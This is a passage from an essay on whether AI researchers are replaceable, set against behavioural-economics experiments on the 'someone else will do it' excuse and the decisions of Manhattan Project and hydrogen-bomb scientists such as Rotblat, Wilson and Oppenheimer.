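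AI is also getting better at deciding what to do next in research. The Next Web describes an experiment that took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. Claude matched the human's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent of the time in April 2026.

These gains don't speed up research by the same amount. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast. People still have to do the parts that AI does badly, and those parts slow down the rest. The Decoder reports that human review of code is the new bottleneck at Anthropic.

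Whether this makes a researcher easier to replace depends on what limits the company's progress. If the limit is computing power, a colleague can take over her chips and agents, and the company loses very little when she leaves. If it is human judgement, she matters more than before. Anthropic has described a possible future, also reported by The Decoder, in which 100 people do the work of 10,000. Each would direct as much work as a hundred people used to do, so losing one who was hard to replace could reduce the company's output by up to 1 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent before. In 2026 it is probably becoming easier to replace people who write code and harder to replace the few who decide what to build.

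Researchers acting together are likely to lose influence as AI does more of the work. In the earlier worked example, half of them left for good and the time needed to build the technology doubled. If AI did half the work and carried on at the same rate without them, the same departures would lengthen that time by only a third. Researchers would keep more of their influence if the AI couldn't make progress without people to check it, but companies are working hard to remove that limit. If a researcher plans to stop only when enough of her colleagues will stop with her, the company may no longer need most of them by the time they agree.

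## Experiments on "if I don't do it, someone else will"

Even if a researcher is replaceable, that may not be why she takes a job. To test whether being replaceable changes what people do, economists have made some participants replaceable and others not, then counted how many in each group accepted money to do something harmful.

### A mouse or ten euros

In 2013 the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech asked several hundred people to choose between money and the life of a mouse. Some decided alone, while others were buyers and sellers in a market where each completed trade killed a mouse. As Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2020) recount in *Morals in multi-unit markets*, 45.9 per cent of those deciding alone would kill a mouse for €10, compared with 75.9 per cent of those in the market.

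Falk and Szech thought the replacement excuse was part of the explanation. The University of Bonn's announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), gives the traders' reasoning as "If I don't buy or sell now, someone else will." It also reports that for goods with no moral significance, people behaved much the same in the market as alone, as one would expect if the market gave them an excuse.

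Falk and Szech's larger market had nine sellers and seven buyers, according to Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*, so a seller who refused could expect one of the two spare sellers to take his place. They also ran a market with one buyer and one seller, where nobody could step in. People were still more willing to let the mouse die there than when they decided alone, so being replaceable can't explain all of the increase. Traders may also have thought more about the bargain than the mouse, or felt that the other party shared the guilt.

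Other economists doubted that the market had any bad effect. Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, argued for exactly the opposite interpretation of the results. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir replicated the main result but attributed it to repetition, because the traders had several chances to give in while the people deciding alone had only one.

Ziegler and colleagues later checked this with donations to charity instead of mice. Among people deciding alone, 49 per cent accepted a payment no larger than the donation to cancel it when they had one chance, and 59 per cent did so at least once when they had four chances. In a simple market, the figures were 62 and 89 per cent. So repetition matters, but the market also seems to have an effect. None of these experiments isolates the effect of replaceability, which would require changing only that and keeping everything else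 the same.

### Groups of eight

Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, came close to that by not using a market. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mainly undergraduates. 124 decided alone whether to take €10 and have one mouse killed. The other 128 were in groups of eight, and each group was responsible for eight mice. Each member could take €10 or refuse it, but if even one took the money, all eight mice died. Members chose at the same time, without knowing the others' choices.

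Deciding in a group changed how likely each person was to be pivotal, meaning that her choice alone would decide the outcome. A person deciding alone was certain to be pivotal, but a group member was pivotal only if the other seven all refused the money.

In the groups, 58.6 per cent of participants took the money, compared with 46.0 per cent of those deciding alone. Every mouse in every group died, and most of those who took the money could truthfully have said that the mice would have died anyway, because somebody else in their group took it too.

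Assuming that being in a group put nobody off, about 46 of every 100 people would have taken the money even alone, 13 took it only because they were in a group, and 41 would have refused either way. "Someone else will do it" would then be a real reason for the 13 and at most an excuse for the 46. The sceptics would be right about most of the people who took the money, but wrong that the belief never changes what anyone does.

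The split is uncertain, though, because a group member who took the money helped to kill eight mice, while a person deciding alone killed only one. Falk and colleagues estimate that only 8.9 per cent of people would kill eight mice for €10 if the decision were theirs alone. If that is right, being in a group swayed about 50 people in every 100. But they inferred the 8.9 per cent by comparing group members who had different beliefs about what the others would do, and they assumed that people who care more about mice are no more likely to expect others to refuse. People often expect others to share their values, so the 8.9 per cent may be too low.

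A person who cares only about results would take the money, because refusing costs her €10 and saves the eight mice only if the other seven group members also refuse. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of that, she should refuse only if saving the mice is worth more than €100 to her. In the experiment, 41.4 per cent of group members refused, so the chance that seven chosen at random would all refuse was 0.414⁷, or about 1 in 480. At those odds, she should refuse only if saving the mice is worth more than about €4,800 to her.

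Few participants had accurate beliefs about their chance of being pivotal, and a quarter put it above 35 per cent. Those who thought they were more likely to be pivotal were much less likely to take the money. Falk and colleagues expected even more people to take it once they learned how the others behaved. But some people would refuse whatever they learned, since 17.9 per cent of those who were certain that they could not save the mice still turned the money down.

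They then ran a similar experiment with 481 people and a charity for children with cancer. Someone deciding alone could take €10 or let €15 go to the charity. In a group of eight, the charity received €120 only if all eight refused the money. In some groups the members chose at the same time, and in others they chose in turn, knowing what earlier members had done. After the first round, the experimenters announced a surprise second round. The table gives the percentage who took the money.

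| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 39.7% | about 40% |
| In groups, choosing at the same time | 58.3% | 70.8% |
| In groups, choosing in turn | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| Only the person who chose first in each of those groups | 43.3% | 76.7% |

People who went first initially behaved much like people deciding alone. They may have hoped to set an example, and on average they estimated a 31 per cent chance that all seven others would follow. All seven did so in two of the 17 groups where the first person refused the money. By the second round, most of the people who went first had given up. Once someone in a group had taken the money, later members knew that the donation was lost, and only eight of the 153 people in that position still refused.

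The participants might have adjusted their beliefs to suit themselves, so Falk and colleagues asked 87 people who had no part in the decisions to estimate how often someone in a group would be pivotal. Their estimates were much the same as the participants', and both were far too high. Participants who wanted an excuse would have estimated too low. The structural biologists Hill and Stein studied, however, greatly overestimated the chance that a rival would publish first, so people don't always underestimate how replaceable they are.

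Falk and colleagues also calculated what the same people would do in groups of three. For groups of that size, their model has three outcomes in which everyone's beliefs about the others are correct, with 14, 66 or 86 per cent taking the money. As in the assurance game, a group's behaviour depends on what its members expect of one another. In groups of eight, the model has only one such outcome, and virtually everyone who judges by results takes the money. This is only a calculation, but it suggests that expectations may matter most where a few parties could together prevent the harm. There are few frontier labs, so an agreement among them may be more like the group of three than the group of eight.

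Some people will even pay to be less clearly responsible. In an earlier paper with the same title, Falk and Szech (2016) let each participant choose the probability that a mouse would die and paid them that percentage of €20, so someone who chose 30 per cent received €6. Participants should have chosen 100 per cent if they thought the mouse was worth less than €20, and zero if they thought it was worth more. More than 30 per cent of them chose something in between, and these participants also took longer to decide. Fewer people saved the mouse for certain than when the only options were to kill it or save it.

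Falk and Szech concluded that people in a moral conflict like to hide behind an uncertain outcome. Some participants may instead have valued the first few euros more than the last few. But if Falk and Szech are right, people who feel uneasy about a harmful project may prefer to join a large one, where they can't tell whether their own work matters.

### Markets where anyone can step in

In a market where each person can trade only once, someone who refuses can often prevent a trade. Ziegler and colleagues tested what happens when people lose that power. In Amsterdam, they put participants into markets of five buyers and five sellers. Each trade earned money for the buyer and the seller but cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. Early trades gave the two traders €3.80 to share, while the last ones gave them only 20 cents.

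They compared three kinds of market, each with 100 participants, and another 81 people who decided alone. The middle column below gives the number of trades as a percentage of the number entirely selfish traders would make. The last column gives the percentage of participants who tried to make one of the 20-cent trades.

| Limit on each trader | Trades made | Tried to trade for a share of 20 cents |
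|---|---|---|
| One trade | 75.5% | 16% |
| Three trades | 78.3% | 32% |
| No limit, so one trader could serve the whole market | 99% | 83% |

In a practice round with no donations at stake, participants in every market made every possible trade, so concern for the charity explains why people held back in the first two markets. That concern had almost no effect in the third. Participants deciding alone wanted an average of €1.42 to cancel a €1.50 donation. In the market without limits, most would do it for a few cents.

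A few unscrupulous traders could have produced the same total because, with no limits on trading, they could have made all the trades that others declined. Ziegler and colleagues tested this by forming markets only from people whose concern for the charity was close to average, and telling the participants this. Traders in these markets behaved about as selfishly as those in the others. In the original experiment, 72 per cent of the traders who cared more than average about the donations tried to make 20-cent trades.

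In the version of the study published in 2024, Ziegler and colleagues added an experiment on how beliefs about other traders affect trading. They gave traders real information from earlier sessions. Some learned that most people in an earlier market had tried to make a late trade, and others that nobody had. Those who expected more competition traded more. This is better evidence than a correlation because the experimenters chose who received which information.

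Ziegler and colleagues also asked participants how socially appropriate it was to cancel a donation for €1. They paid participants who gave the most common answer in their session, so the ratings measure what people think others would approve of. On average, participants rated it "somewhat socially inappropriate", and traders whom anyone could replace were no more lenient than traders with a limit of three. The traders seem to have acted on the replacement argument without expecting others to accept it. This suggests they weren't using it only to impress others, though they may still have used it to reassure themselves.

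Afterwards, participants underestimated how much the other traders had cared about the donations when deciding alone. They had watched people trade selfishly and taken it as a sign of bad character, although most had probably traded because they expected others to. A researcher who sees colleagues building a technology could make the same mistake and conclude that nobody else has doubts about it.

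Trading also left people less generous. When they decided alone again at the end, those who had traded in the market without limits wanted about 20 cents less to cancel a donation than they had at the start. But the drop was almost the same after the market with a limit of three, so replaceability doesn't explain it.

### When a social norm condemns the act

Some experiments find that people resist the excuse that someone else will do it if they don't. In a working paper, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir reported that people did not use this excuse if a social norm classed the selfish act as immoral. Where no such norm existed, people were more inclined to act selfishly if somebody else could do so in their place.

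Bartling and Özdemir (2023) published the paper under the same title but with much more cautious wording. They described the data as "consistent with the possibility" that a clear norm can limit the effect of the excuse, whereas the 2017 version made a direct claim about what people do. The difference matters because an experiment can fail to detect an effect that exists, especially a small one. The later wording allows for the possibility that a norm weakens the excuse without eliminating its effect, or that the results have some other explanation.

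Ziegler and colleagues found almost the opposite, since their traders recognised a norm but broke it. Their paper also cites a voting experiment by Brütt, Schram and Sonnemans (2020), in which making each person's vote less likely to decide the outcome had mixed effects.

The results may be split because the norms differed in strength. Most of Ziegler and colleagues' participants thought it wrong to take €1 and cancel a donation, but on average only "somewhat" wrong, and people may keep a stricter rule even when they are replaceable. The traders in that study also repeatedly saw others break the norm, which may have mattered too. Similarly, in the Bonn charity experiment, people who could see that someone had already taken the money nearly always took it themselves. But seeing others misbehave can't be the whole explanation, because the excuse also worked in groups whose members chose at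 the same time.

The effect of being replaceable may depend mostly on whether the norm forbids causing a harm or forbids the act itself. If people think canceling a vaccine donation is wrong only because children then go without vaccine, there is no reason to object once the donation will be lost anyway. But being replaceable doesn't improve an act that people think is wrong in itself, as many think taking a bribe is. This explanation would fit the results on both sides, though testing it would require an experiment that varies both the norm and replaceability. It would also mean that the replacement argument has less force for a chemist asked to make nerve gas, which most people think nobody should do, than for an engineer asked to train a more capable AI model.

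Danzer and Holzmann (2025) tried to explain the disagreement in *Excuse My Behavior*, a preregistered study whose results are preliminary. They surveyed 2,369 people in Germany, a far broader sample than the usual students, and gave each three choices between a cheaper product and one with lower carbon emissions. One choice was between an €85 flight from Munich to Paris and a €110 train journey that took the same time. The others were between apples from New Zealand and Germany, and between ordinary and organic cotton shirts. The researchers carried out one of these choices for one in five participants, who received either the money saved or a donation to a climate charity in their name.

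Danzer and Holzmann randomly divided people into four groups. A control group saw only the products. A second group also read neutral facts, such as that both the plane and the train would run and still had tickets. A third group read the same facts and a "replacement excuse", such as that someone else might take the seat on the flight if they didn't. A fourth group read the facts and a "waste excuse", such as that the seat might stay empty.

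Compared with the control group, the replacement excuse raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points and the share choosing the ordinary shirt by 5.4 points, although the shirt result was statistically weak. It had no clear effect on the choice of apples. The waste excuse had about twice the effect on flights and shirts, at 12.1 and 11.5 points, and raised the share choosing New Zealand apples by 7.9 points. The neutral facts alone had no significant effect on any choice.

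These effects are modest, but a single sentence produced them without any change in the facts about the flight. People in the Bonn and Amsterdam experiments really were replaceable, whereas those in the German survey were given only a suggestion that they might be. That suggestion was a poor argument, because airlines eventually run fewer flights if fewer people buy tickets. So hearing the excuse can influence people even when they have no good evidence that it is true.

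The waste excuse may work better because it gives people a reason to act as well as removing a reason to refuse. The participation argument is similar, since refusing would make things worse under either one.

Changes in norms don't explain the effect of the replacement excuse very well. After reading the excuse, people thought buying the New Zealand apples was more acceptable, but they were no more likely to choose them. They were more likely to choose the flight, but didn't think flying was significantly more acceptable. They did expect the share of other people who would fly to be 3.7 percentage points higher. As in the Amsterdam markets, people's choices seem to have depended more on what they expected others to do than on what they expected others to approve of.

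### Learning to like what seems certain

Believing that something will happen can also change how much people want it to. Kay, Jimenez and Jost (*Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, 2002) surveyed 288 people in California in the week before the 2000 American presidential election. Each person read one of five forecasts, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, then rated how desirable each candidate's victory would be.

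Republicans viewed a Gore presidency more favorably the more likely they thought it was, and a Bush presidency less favorably as it became less likely. Democrats likewise viewed Gore less favorably as his presidency became less likely, and Bush slightly more favorably as his became more likely. People who supported neither party did not show this pattern, perhaps because they cared less who won.

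A forecast that a candidate will win also shows that he is popular, and his popularity could have changed people's minds. The second experiment avoided this problem. Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that the university's trustees saw a 20, 50 or 80 per cent chance of a change in tuition fees. Students rated a very large change more favourably the likelier it seemed, but likelihood made no difference to their ratings of a small one. The effect held even for a large increase, though students still disliked it.

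These people seem to have been preparing for an outcome they would have to live with. They weren't responsible for it, so they weren't excusing anything they had done. If people react to technology in the same way, a confident forecast of AGI could soften opposition among those who fear it most. This would add to the effect MacKenzie described, in which people who disliked accurate missiles kept quiet because they thought them unstoppable. Those people still disapproved of the missiles, whereas Kay and colleagues' participants began to disapprove less of the outcome they expected.

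Psychologist Kristin Laurin studied whether people view an expected change differently once it arrives. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports that she surveyed 29 San Francisco residents the day before the city's 2014 ban on plastic water bottles took effect and 50 during the following week, and that the later group viewed the ban more favourably. The samples were very small, and she found the participants through a Facebook page, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

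Her study of smokers in Ontario is better, because she questioned the same people twice. In 2015 the province banned smoking in several kinds of public place, such as restaurant patios. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, smokers who answered a second survey after the ban began said they had done less of their smoking in those places than they had first reported. Smokers who answered the second survey just before the ban didn't change their answers. Since the question was about past behaviour, the ban can't have changed the true answer. The smokers surveyed after it began had apparently revised their memories so that the ban seemed a smaller loss. In a third study, Laurin found that Americans viewed Donald Trump's presidency more favourably in the three days after his first inauguration than just before it.

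In all three cases people already knew the change was coming, yet their attitudes or memories shifted when it took effect. So people may partly accept a technology when it is forecast, and accept it more once it arrives. Neither effect is guaranteed, and psychologists have also found that people sometimes value a freedom more when it is threatened. The Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?* notes that American support for abortion rights rose in the year after the Supreme Court's *Roe v. Wade* decision, but attitudes shifted less after the court legalised same-sex marriage.

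### From ten euros to a career

The people in these experiments were mostly students or consumers making small choices, and none were researchers choosing what to work on. A participant who takes €10 in Bonn is soon finished with the experiment, whereas a researcher who takes a job has years to acquire more reasons to stay and a greater need for an excuse. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief at Enron who helped hide its losses before it collapsed in 2001. He said that if he had ever refused, the company would "have just found another CFO", but that this didn't excuse what he did. He was looking back on years of decisions, and an experiment with one or two rounds can't show how such a belief develops over that time.

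Higher stakes could make people more or less likely to use this excuse. A large salary gives them more reason to look for an excuse, but they may also think harder about a choice that could contribute to thousands of deaths. A tiny chance of saving eight mice was worth less than €10 to most people, but even a tiny chance of preventing a catastrophe can matter more than a salary.

The Bonn and Amsterdam experiments also fixed the harm in advance. The mouse died whoever took the money, and no trader could make a cancelled donation less harmful. The experiments therefore test the replacement argument but not the participation argument. To test the participation argument, an experimenter would have to let participants reduce the harm by joining in, then measure how many of those who joined for that reason did reduce it.

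Finally, the participants could not make agreements. Falk and colleagues forbade them to talk, and ran the mouse experiment in six rooms of a concert hall over two days so that people in different sessions had little chance to talk to each other. Eight people who could have talked might have agreed to save the mice, although any one of them could still have broken the agreement for €10. Unlike the participants, researchers can talk to their colleagues, sign letters and resign together.

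## Nuclear weapons scientists

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb in the Second World War, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. By December 1944 the project's leaders knew that Germany wasn't close. Yet historians know of only one scientist who left Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, for that reason.

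Much of the evidence about these scientists' motives comes from interviews and memoirs produced decades later. Letters, minutes and speeches from the time are scarcer, and they don't always match the later accounts.

### The race against Germany

Two chemists in Berlin discovered in December 1938 that uranium atoms could split. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that this might lead to a bomb. *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg's last reactor experiment* (Park, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) points out that Germany had already started the world's first atomic project in April 1939, so the letter was a call for the second. Until 1942 the Americans mostly described their work as catching up with Germany.

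Allied scientists who feared a German bomb had a stronger argument than "if I don't do it, someone else will", because they thought it mattered enormously whether Hitler was the only one with a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who moved to Liverpool in 1939, wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that Hitler would not dare to use his. This was a form of the participation argument, and few people who have used it since have had as good a reason to think their rival would be worse.

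The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939. Germany had Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive, and its military took control of nuclear research as soon as war broke out, nearly three years before the American army set up its equivalent. But Germany gave the work a low priority after military setbacks in 1942, and its scientists never came close to building a bomb. Park and colleagues used old documents and surviving pieces of uranium to reconstruct Heisenberg's last reactor experiment, in the village of Haigerloch in April 1945. A reactor keeps running only if each generation of splitting atoms releases enough neutrons to split at least as many again. At Haigerloch each generation was about 94 per cent as large as the one before, so after ten generations the reaction would have shrunk to little more than half its original size.

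Heisenberg wrote in 1947 that a relatively small amount of extra uranium would probably have been enough to get his reactor working. Park and colleagues calculate that he needed about twice as much uranium and more than twice as much heavy water, the liquid that slowed the neutrons down, and that Germany didn't have enough of either. German graphite, the main alternative to heavy water, contained too much boron. Without a working reactor Germany could not make plutonium, and it had no plant that could enrich enough uranium for a bomb.

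Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe, showed the Americans how little Germany had done. Its members entered Strasbourg late in 1944 and gathered evidence that Germany had no large-scale bomb project, The New York Review of Books recounts. For about two years, the Americans had been racing a rival that had more or less given up on a bomb. They had overestimated their competitor, as the structural biologists in Hill and Stein's survey did, but underestimating Germany would have been a far worse mistake. Someone who put the chance of a German bomb at only one in ten could still have thought the project necessary.

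Some people with good reason to fear Hitler still refused to work on the bomb. Lise Meitner, an Austrian physicist from a Jewish family, fled Berlin in 1938, and that winter she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out the physics of the nuclear fission that chemists in Berlin had observed. Marnham's *Shadow of the Bomb* names her and Max Born among the few leading physicists who refused to take part in the wartime project. Ruth Lewin Sime's 1996 biography of Meitner reports that she was invited in 1943 to join the British team going to Los Alamos, and answered, "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Frisch went. Her refusal probably didn't delay the bomb, since the project had plenty of physicists. But she was refusing to do a certain kind of work, and as Bernard Williams argued with his example of the unemployed chemist, a person can have good reason to do that even if the work goes ahead.

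### Rotblat leaves

The best-known account of why scientists stayed on the Manhattan Project comes from Rotblat, who left it. He reached Los Alamos early in 1944. In "Leaving the Bomb Project", a 1985 essay that the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History excerpts as *Rotblat Account*, he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, saying at a dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was shocked, because thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day fighting Germany. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Shortly before his death in 2005, he said he had left because of the news about Germany, not because of Groves's remark.

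Rotblat talked to colleagues about their reasons for working on the bomb, both before he resigned and long afterwards. The reason he heard most often was curiosity about whether the theory was right. The scientists who gave this reason meant to debate the bomb's use only after the first test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany was out of the race, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority. Most of the scientists, he wrote, had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

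His list does not include the replacement argument. With Germany out of the race, it would have been hard to name a "someone else" who would build the bomb within the next few years.

Rotblat wrote all this forty years later, and historians have found problems with his story. Wellerstein (2012), in *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, reports the view of Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown that Rotblat was partly pushed out. Groves was in a dispute with the British over French scientists on the project, who wanted to visit their former chief, a known Communist, in newly liberated Paris. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could make his life easier by removing everyone who wasn't British, and Rotblat had kept his Polish citizenship. *Joseph Rotblat, the Bomb and Anomalies from His Archive* (2013) finds that some of Rotblat's papers contradict his account. Brown (2025), in *The physicist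 who fought war and cancer*, calls the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's version "but no less noble".

Even by his own account, Rotblat was slow to act. He said in a 1998 interview that he had realised soon after arriving that Germany could hardly be ahead, because he saw how much effort the Americans were having to put into the bomb. He stayed for most of the year in case the Germans found a short cut. If he was also under pressure to leave, perhaps nobody left Los Alamos purely because the original reason for building the bomb had lapsed.

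### Why Wilson stayed

At Los Alamos, Rotblat had worked in a group led by Robert Wilson, a young American who had been a pacifist before the war. Wilson was among those most troubled by the bomb, but he stayed to the end. In *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary from around 1980 whose transcript is in the American Archive, he says that given everything he believed, he cannot understand why he didn't walk away when Germany was defeated. He says that leaving "simply was not in the air" and that he knew of nobody who had suggested it or done it.

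Yet Rotblat, a member of Wilson's own group, had left the project a few months earlier. Security officers had forbidden him to tell anyone his reason, and he had agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He didn't publish the real reason until 1985, so Wilson had apparently still not heard it when he spoke to the film-makers. Nobody can know whether others would have followed Rotblat if he had been free to talk, but under the rule his example couldn't influence them.

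Wilson did get people to discuss whether the whole project should continue. In the Nuclear Museum's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview*, recorded in 1982, he describes putting up notices for a meeting on the "Impact of the Gadget" (the bomb), which he thought took place between January and April 1945. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, warned him that the meeting would get him into trouble with the security officers, but came anyway and dominated the discussion. Wilson remembered about 20 people attending, though in the film he had said 30 to 50.

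Oppenheimer pointed out that delegates would soon meet in San Francisco to set up the United Nations. If the military kept the bomb secret, the delegates would plan the peace without knowing such a weapon was possible. Those at the meeting agreed to finish the bomb and demonstrate it. The delegates needed to know, Wilson said, because "if we could do it, then anybody could do it". This claim of inevitability came about two years after Wilson had joined, and it helped persuade people who had doubts to go back to work. In the same interview, he called their conclusion a "rationalization".

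The claim proved true when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. But the plan to demonstrate the bomb before the United Nations was founded missed its deadline, because delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test. The organisation didn't formally exist until October, so a demonstration in July was arguably still in time. Even so, there is no record of anyone at Los Alamos slowing down in June because the deadline was about to pass.

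### What held them there

Fear of Germany may have been why most of these scientists joined, but it evidently wasn't what kept them at work in 1945. They could have found other reasons to stay by the time that fear was gone.

Scientists also had other reasons to stay. The war with Japan was still killing people, and ending it sooner was a real reason to continue, whether or not it was a good enough one. Some scientists may not have known about the Alsos findings. Robert S. Norris, Groves's biographer, writes in a comment on Wellerstein's article that Groves accepted them by early December 1944 but tried to limit the news so that people would keep working. When Rotblat asked to leave, intelligence officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He could prove that much of it was invented, but few people would have wanted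 to face similar accusations.

But everyone knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and Oppenheimer's brother Frank, also a physicist on the project, recalls in the film that "nobody slowed up one little bit". He thought they kept going because the machinery "had caught us in its trap" and they were anxious to see the thing work, not because of Japan.

Scientists could stay on the project and still object to how the bomb would be used. Leo Szilard, who had helped write Einstein's letter in 1939, circulated a petition in July 1945 urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had refused detailed public terms of surrender. About 70 scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory signed. Szilard had said he pressed for the bomb because of Germany, and his change of position when the facts changed is good evidence that he meant it.

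Most of the leading scientists returned to their universities within a year or so of Japan's surrender, although Los Alamos wanted people to design better bombs. If they had been unable to resist an interesting problem, more of them would have stayed. The war probably did more to keep them at Los Alamos than Frank Oppenheimer remembered.

Robert Oppenheimer gave his own explanation on 2 November 1945, in a speech to the scientists of Los Alamos that the laboratory republished in 2023 as *Farewell, Los Alamos*. It is the best record from the time of what they had been telling one another. They had feared that the enemy would get there first, he said, but this "wore off a little" as victory became certain. Some people were curious, or wanted an adventure. Others argued that since the bomb was possible, the world ought to know about it and deal with it, and that the United States was the place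 where it was least likely to lead to disaster. Oppenheimer thought he had said all these things himself at one time or another. He then gave what he considered the real reason:

> "If you are a scientist, you cannot stop such a thing."

Oppenheimer called the work "an organic necessity", because scientists believe that it is good to find out how the world works. Wilson's colleagues thought that others could build the bomb, whereas Oppenheimer was saying that people like them could not have refused to build it. But Meitner had refused, and by then Oppenheimer had also refused to build a different weapon.

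### The first refusal of the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat forms of hydrogen until their atoms fuse. The fuel is cheap and a designer can keep adding more, so there is no limit to how powerful the bomb can be. Physicists at Los Alamos worked on the idea during the war and called it the Super.

In September 1945 a panel of four scientists, including Oppenheimer, advised the government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Arthur Compton, a member of the panel, wrote that they would rather lose a war than win one through the human disaster the weapon would cause. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) notes that the Super raised unanswered basic questions of physics, so the panel was rejecting the principle that scientists must always try to find things out. About five weeks later, Oppenheimer told Los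 Alamos that scientists cannot stop such a thing as the work on the atomic bomb.

Edward Teller, the Super's main champion, disagreed with the panel. "If the development is possible, it is out of our powers to prevent it," he wrote to Enrico Fermi on 31 October 1945. "All that we can do is to retard its completion by some years." Teller went straight from the possibility of the weapon to the conclusion that nobody could stop it. He conceded that his opponents could delay it by years, but he thought delay was no use, because the world would control the danger better if it knew how great the danger was. At the time, though, nobody had a hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb, so a few years' delay might have helped treaty negotiators a good deal.

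The letters and minutes that Galison and Bernstein collected show that most of the physicists changed sides, some more than once, though later accounts tend to divide them into one camp led by Oppenheimer and another led by Teller.

| | Up to mid-1945 | Autumn 1945 | 1947–48 | October 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State of the world | War | Hope for international control | Talks with the Soviet Union have failed | The Soviet Union has tested an atomic bomb |
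| Oppenheimer | For | Against | Uneasily for slow work | Against |
| Fermi | For | Against | For | Against, unless the Soviet Union builds one |
| Ernest Lawrence | For | Against | Pays little attention | Strongly for |
| Teller | For | For | For | For |

Oppenheimer and Fermi opposed the hydrogen bomb while they thought the great powers might agree to control it, and accepted work on it when that hope faded. This is how people behave if their choice depends on what they expect a rival to do. But Lawrence and Oppenheimer learned of the Soviet atomic bomb in the same week, and the news led Lawrence to campaign for the hydrogen bomb and Oppenheimer to oppose it.

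In October 1949, Lawrence and his colleague Luis Alvarez went to Washington and warned that the Soviet Union might already be ahead. Alvarez gave the same explanation at a hearing in 1954, where, according to Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said his overpowering reason had been the fear of waking up one day to pictures of a hydrogen bomb exploding off Siberia. A congressional committee's memorandum from that month in 1949 records both men saying much the same thing, so in this case the later testimony is reliable.

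### The committee's advice

Eight members of the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission, met at the end of October 1949 to consider an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. Oppenheimer chaired the meeting. Nine days before the committee's report, he had written to James Conant, the president of Harvard and a fellow member, that it would be "folly to oppose the exploration of this weapon" and that "it had to be done". But he then signed a statement saying that the bomb should never be produced.

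The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, but none of its members wanted to make that effort. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the bomb might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should give it up unconditionally. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed asking other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought such a pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test.

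The majority also answered the claim that the Russians would build it anyway, saying it was "by no means certain" that the Soviet Union would succeed within ten years. But they mainly argued that building an American Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own, and that if the Soviet Union ever used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. A country that accepts this argument should hold back even if it expects its rival to build the weapon. The committee's case therefore depended on whether coming second would be bearable, even if the hydrogen bomb was inevitable. Advocates of racing often leave out the possibility that a country could bear coming second.

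Rabi doubted that the advice would make any difference. The commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, noted in his diary during the meeting that Rabi expected the government to go ahead and thought the only question was who would be willing to join in. Truman did go ahead, announcing on 31 January 1950 that the United States would pursue the weapon. But Rabi had signed the statement calling the weapon evil, so he evidently didn't think that predicting a decision obliged him to support it.

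### "Technically sweet"

Scientists often quote Oppenheimer's remark about technically sweet work, as Geoffrey Hinton did, to explain why people build dangerous things. Oppenheimer made it on 13 April 1954, while defending himself at a government hearing that would end his access to secrets. *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002) reproduces the testimony: "when you see something that is technically sweet, you go ahead and do it". He added that you argue about what to do with it only after the technical success.

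One of the charges against Oppenheimer was that he had obstructed the hydrogen bomb. The design that the committee considered in 1949 was clumsy and might never have worked. In 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a far better one, and Oppenheimer stopped objecting. When he explained this change to people who suspected him of disloyalty, he said he could hardly imagine the committee's report having the same tone if its members had known in 1949 what they knew by early 1951.

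Oppenheimer's explanation was convenient at such a hearing because it presented a moral objection as a technical one. It had some basis, since the 1949 report does say that the committee's reasons came "in large part from the technical nature of the super". But the six members who wanted to give up the weapon unconditionally based their case on the danger to mankind, which a better design would only have made more real. When the government's lawyer asked whether their statement had opposed only a crash programme, Oppenheimer admitted, according to Time, that it had "opposed the program". The remark is good evidence that an elegant idea weakened his resistance in 1951, but it does little to show that scientists always go ahead, since he was explaining why he and seven others had once advised the government not to.

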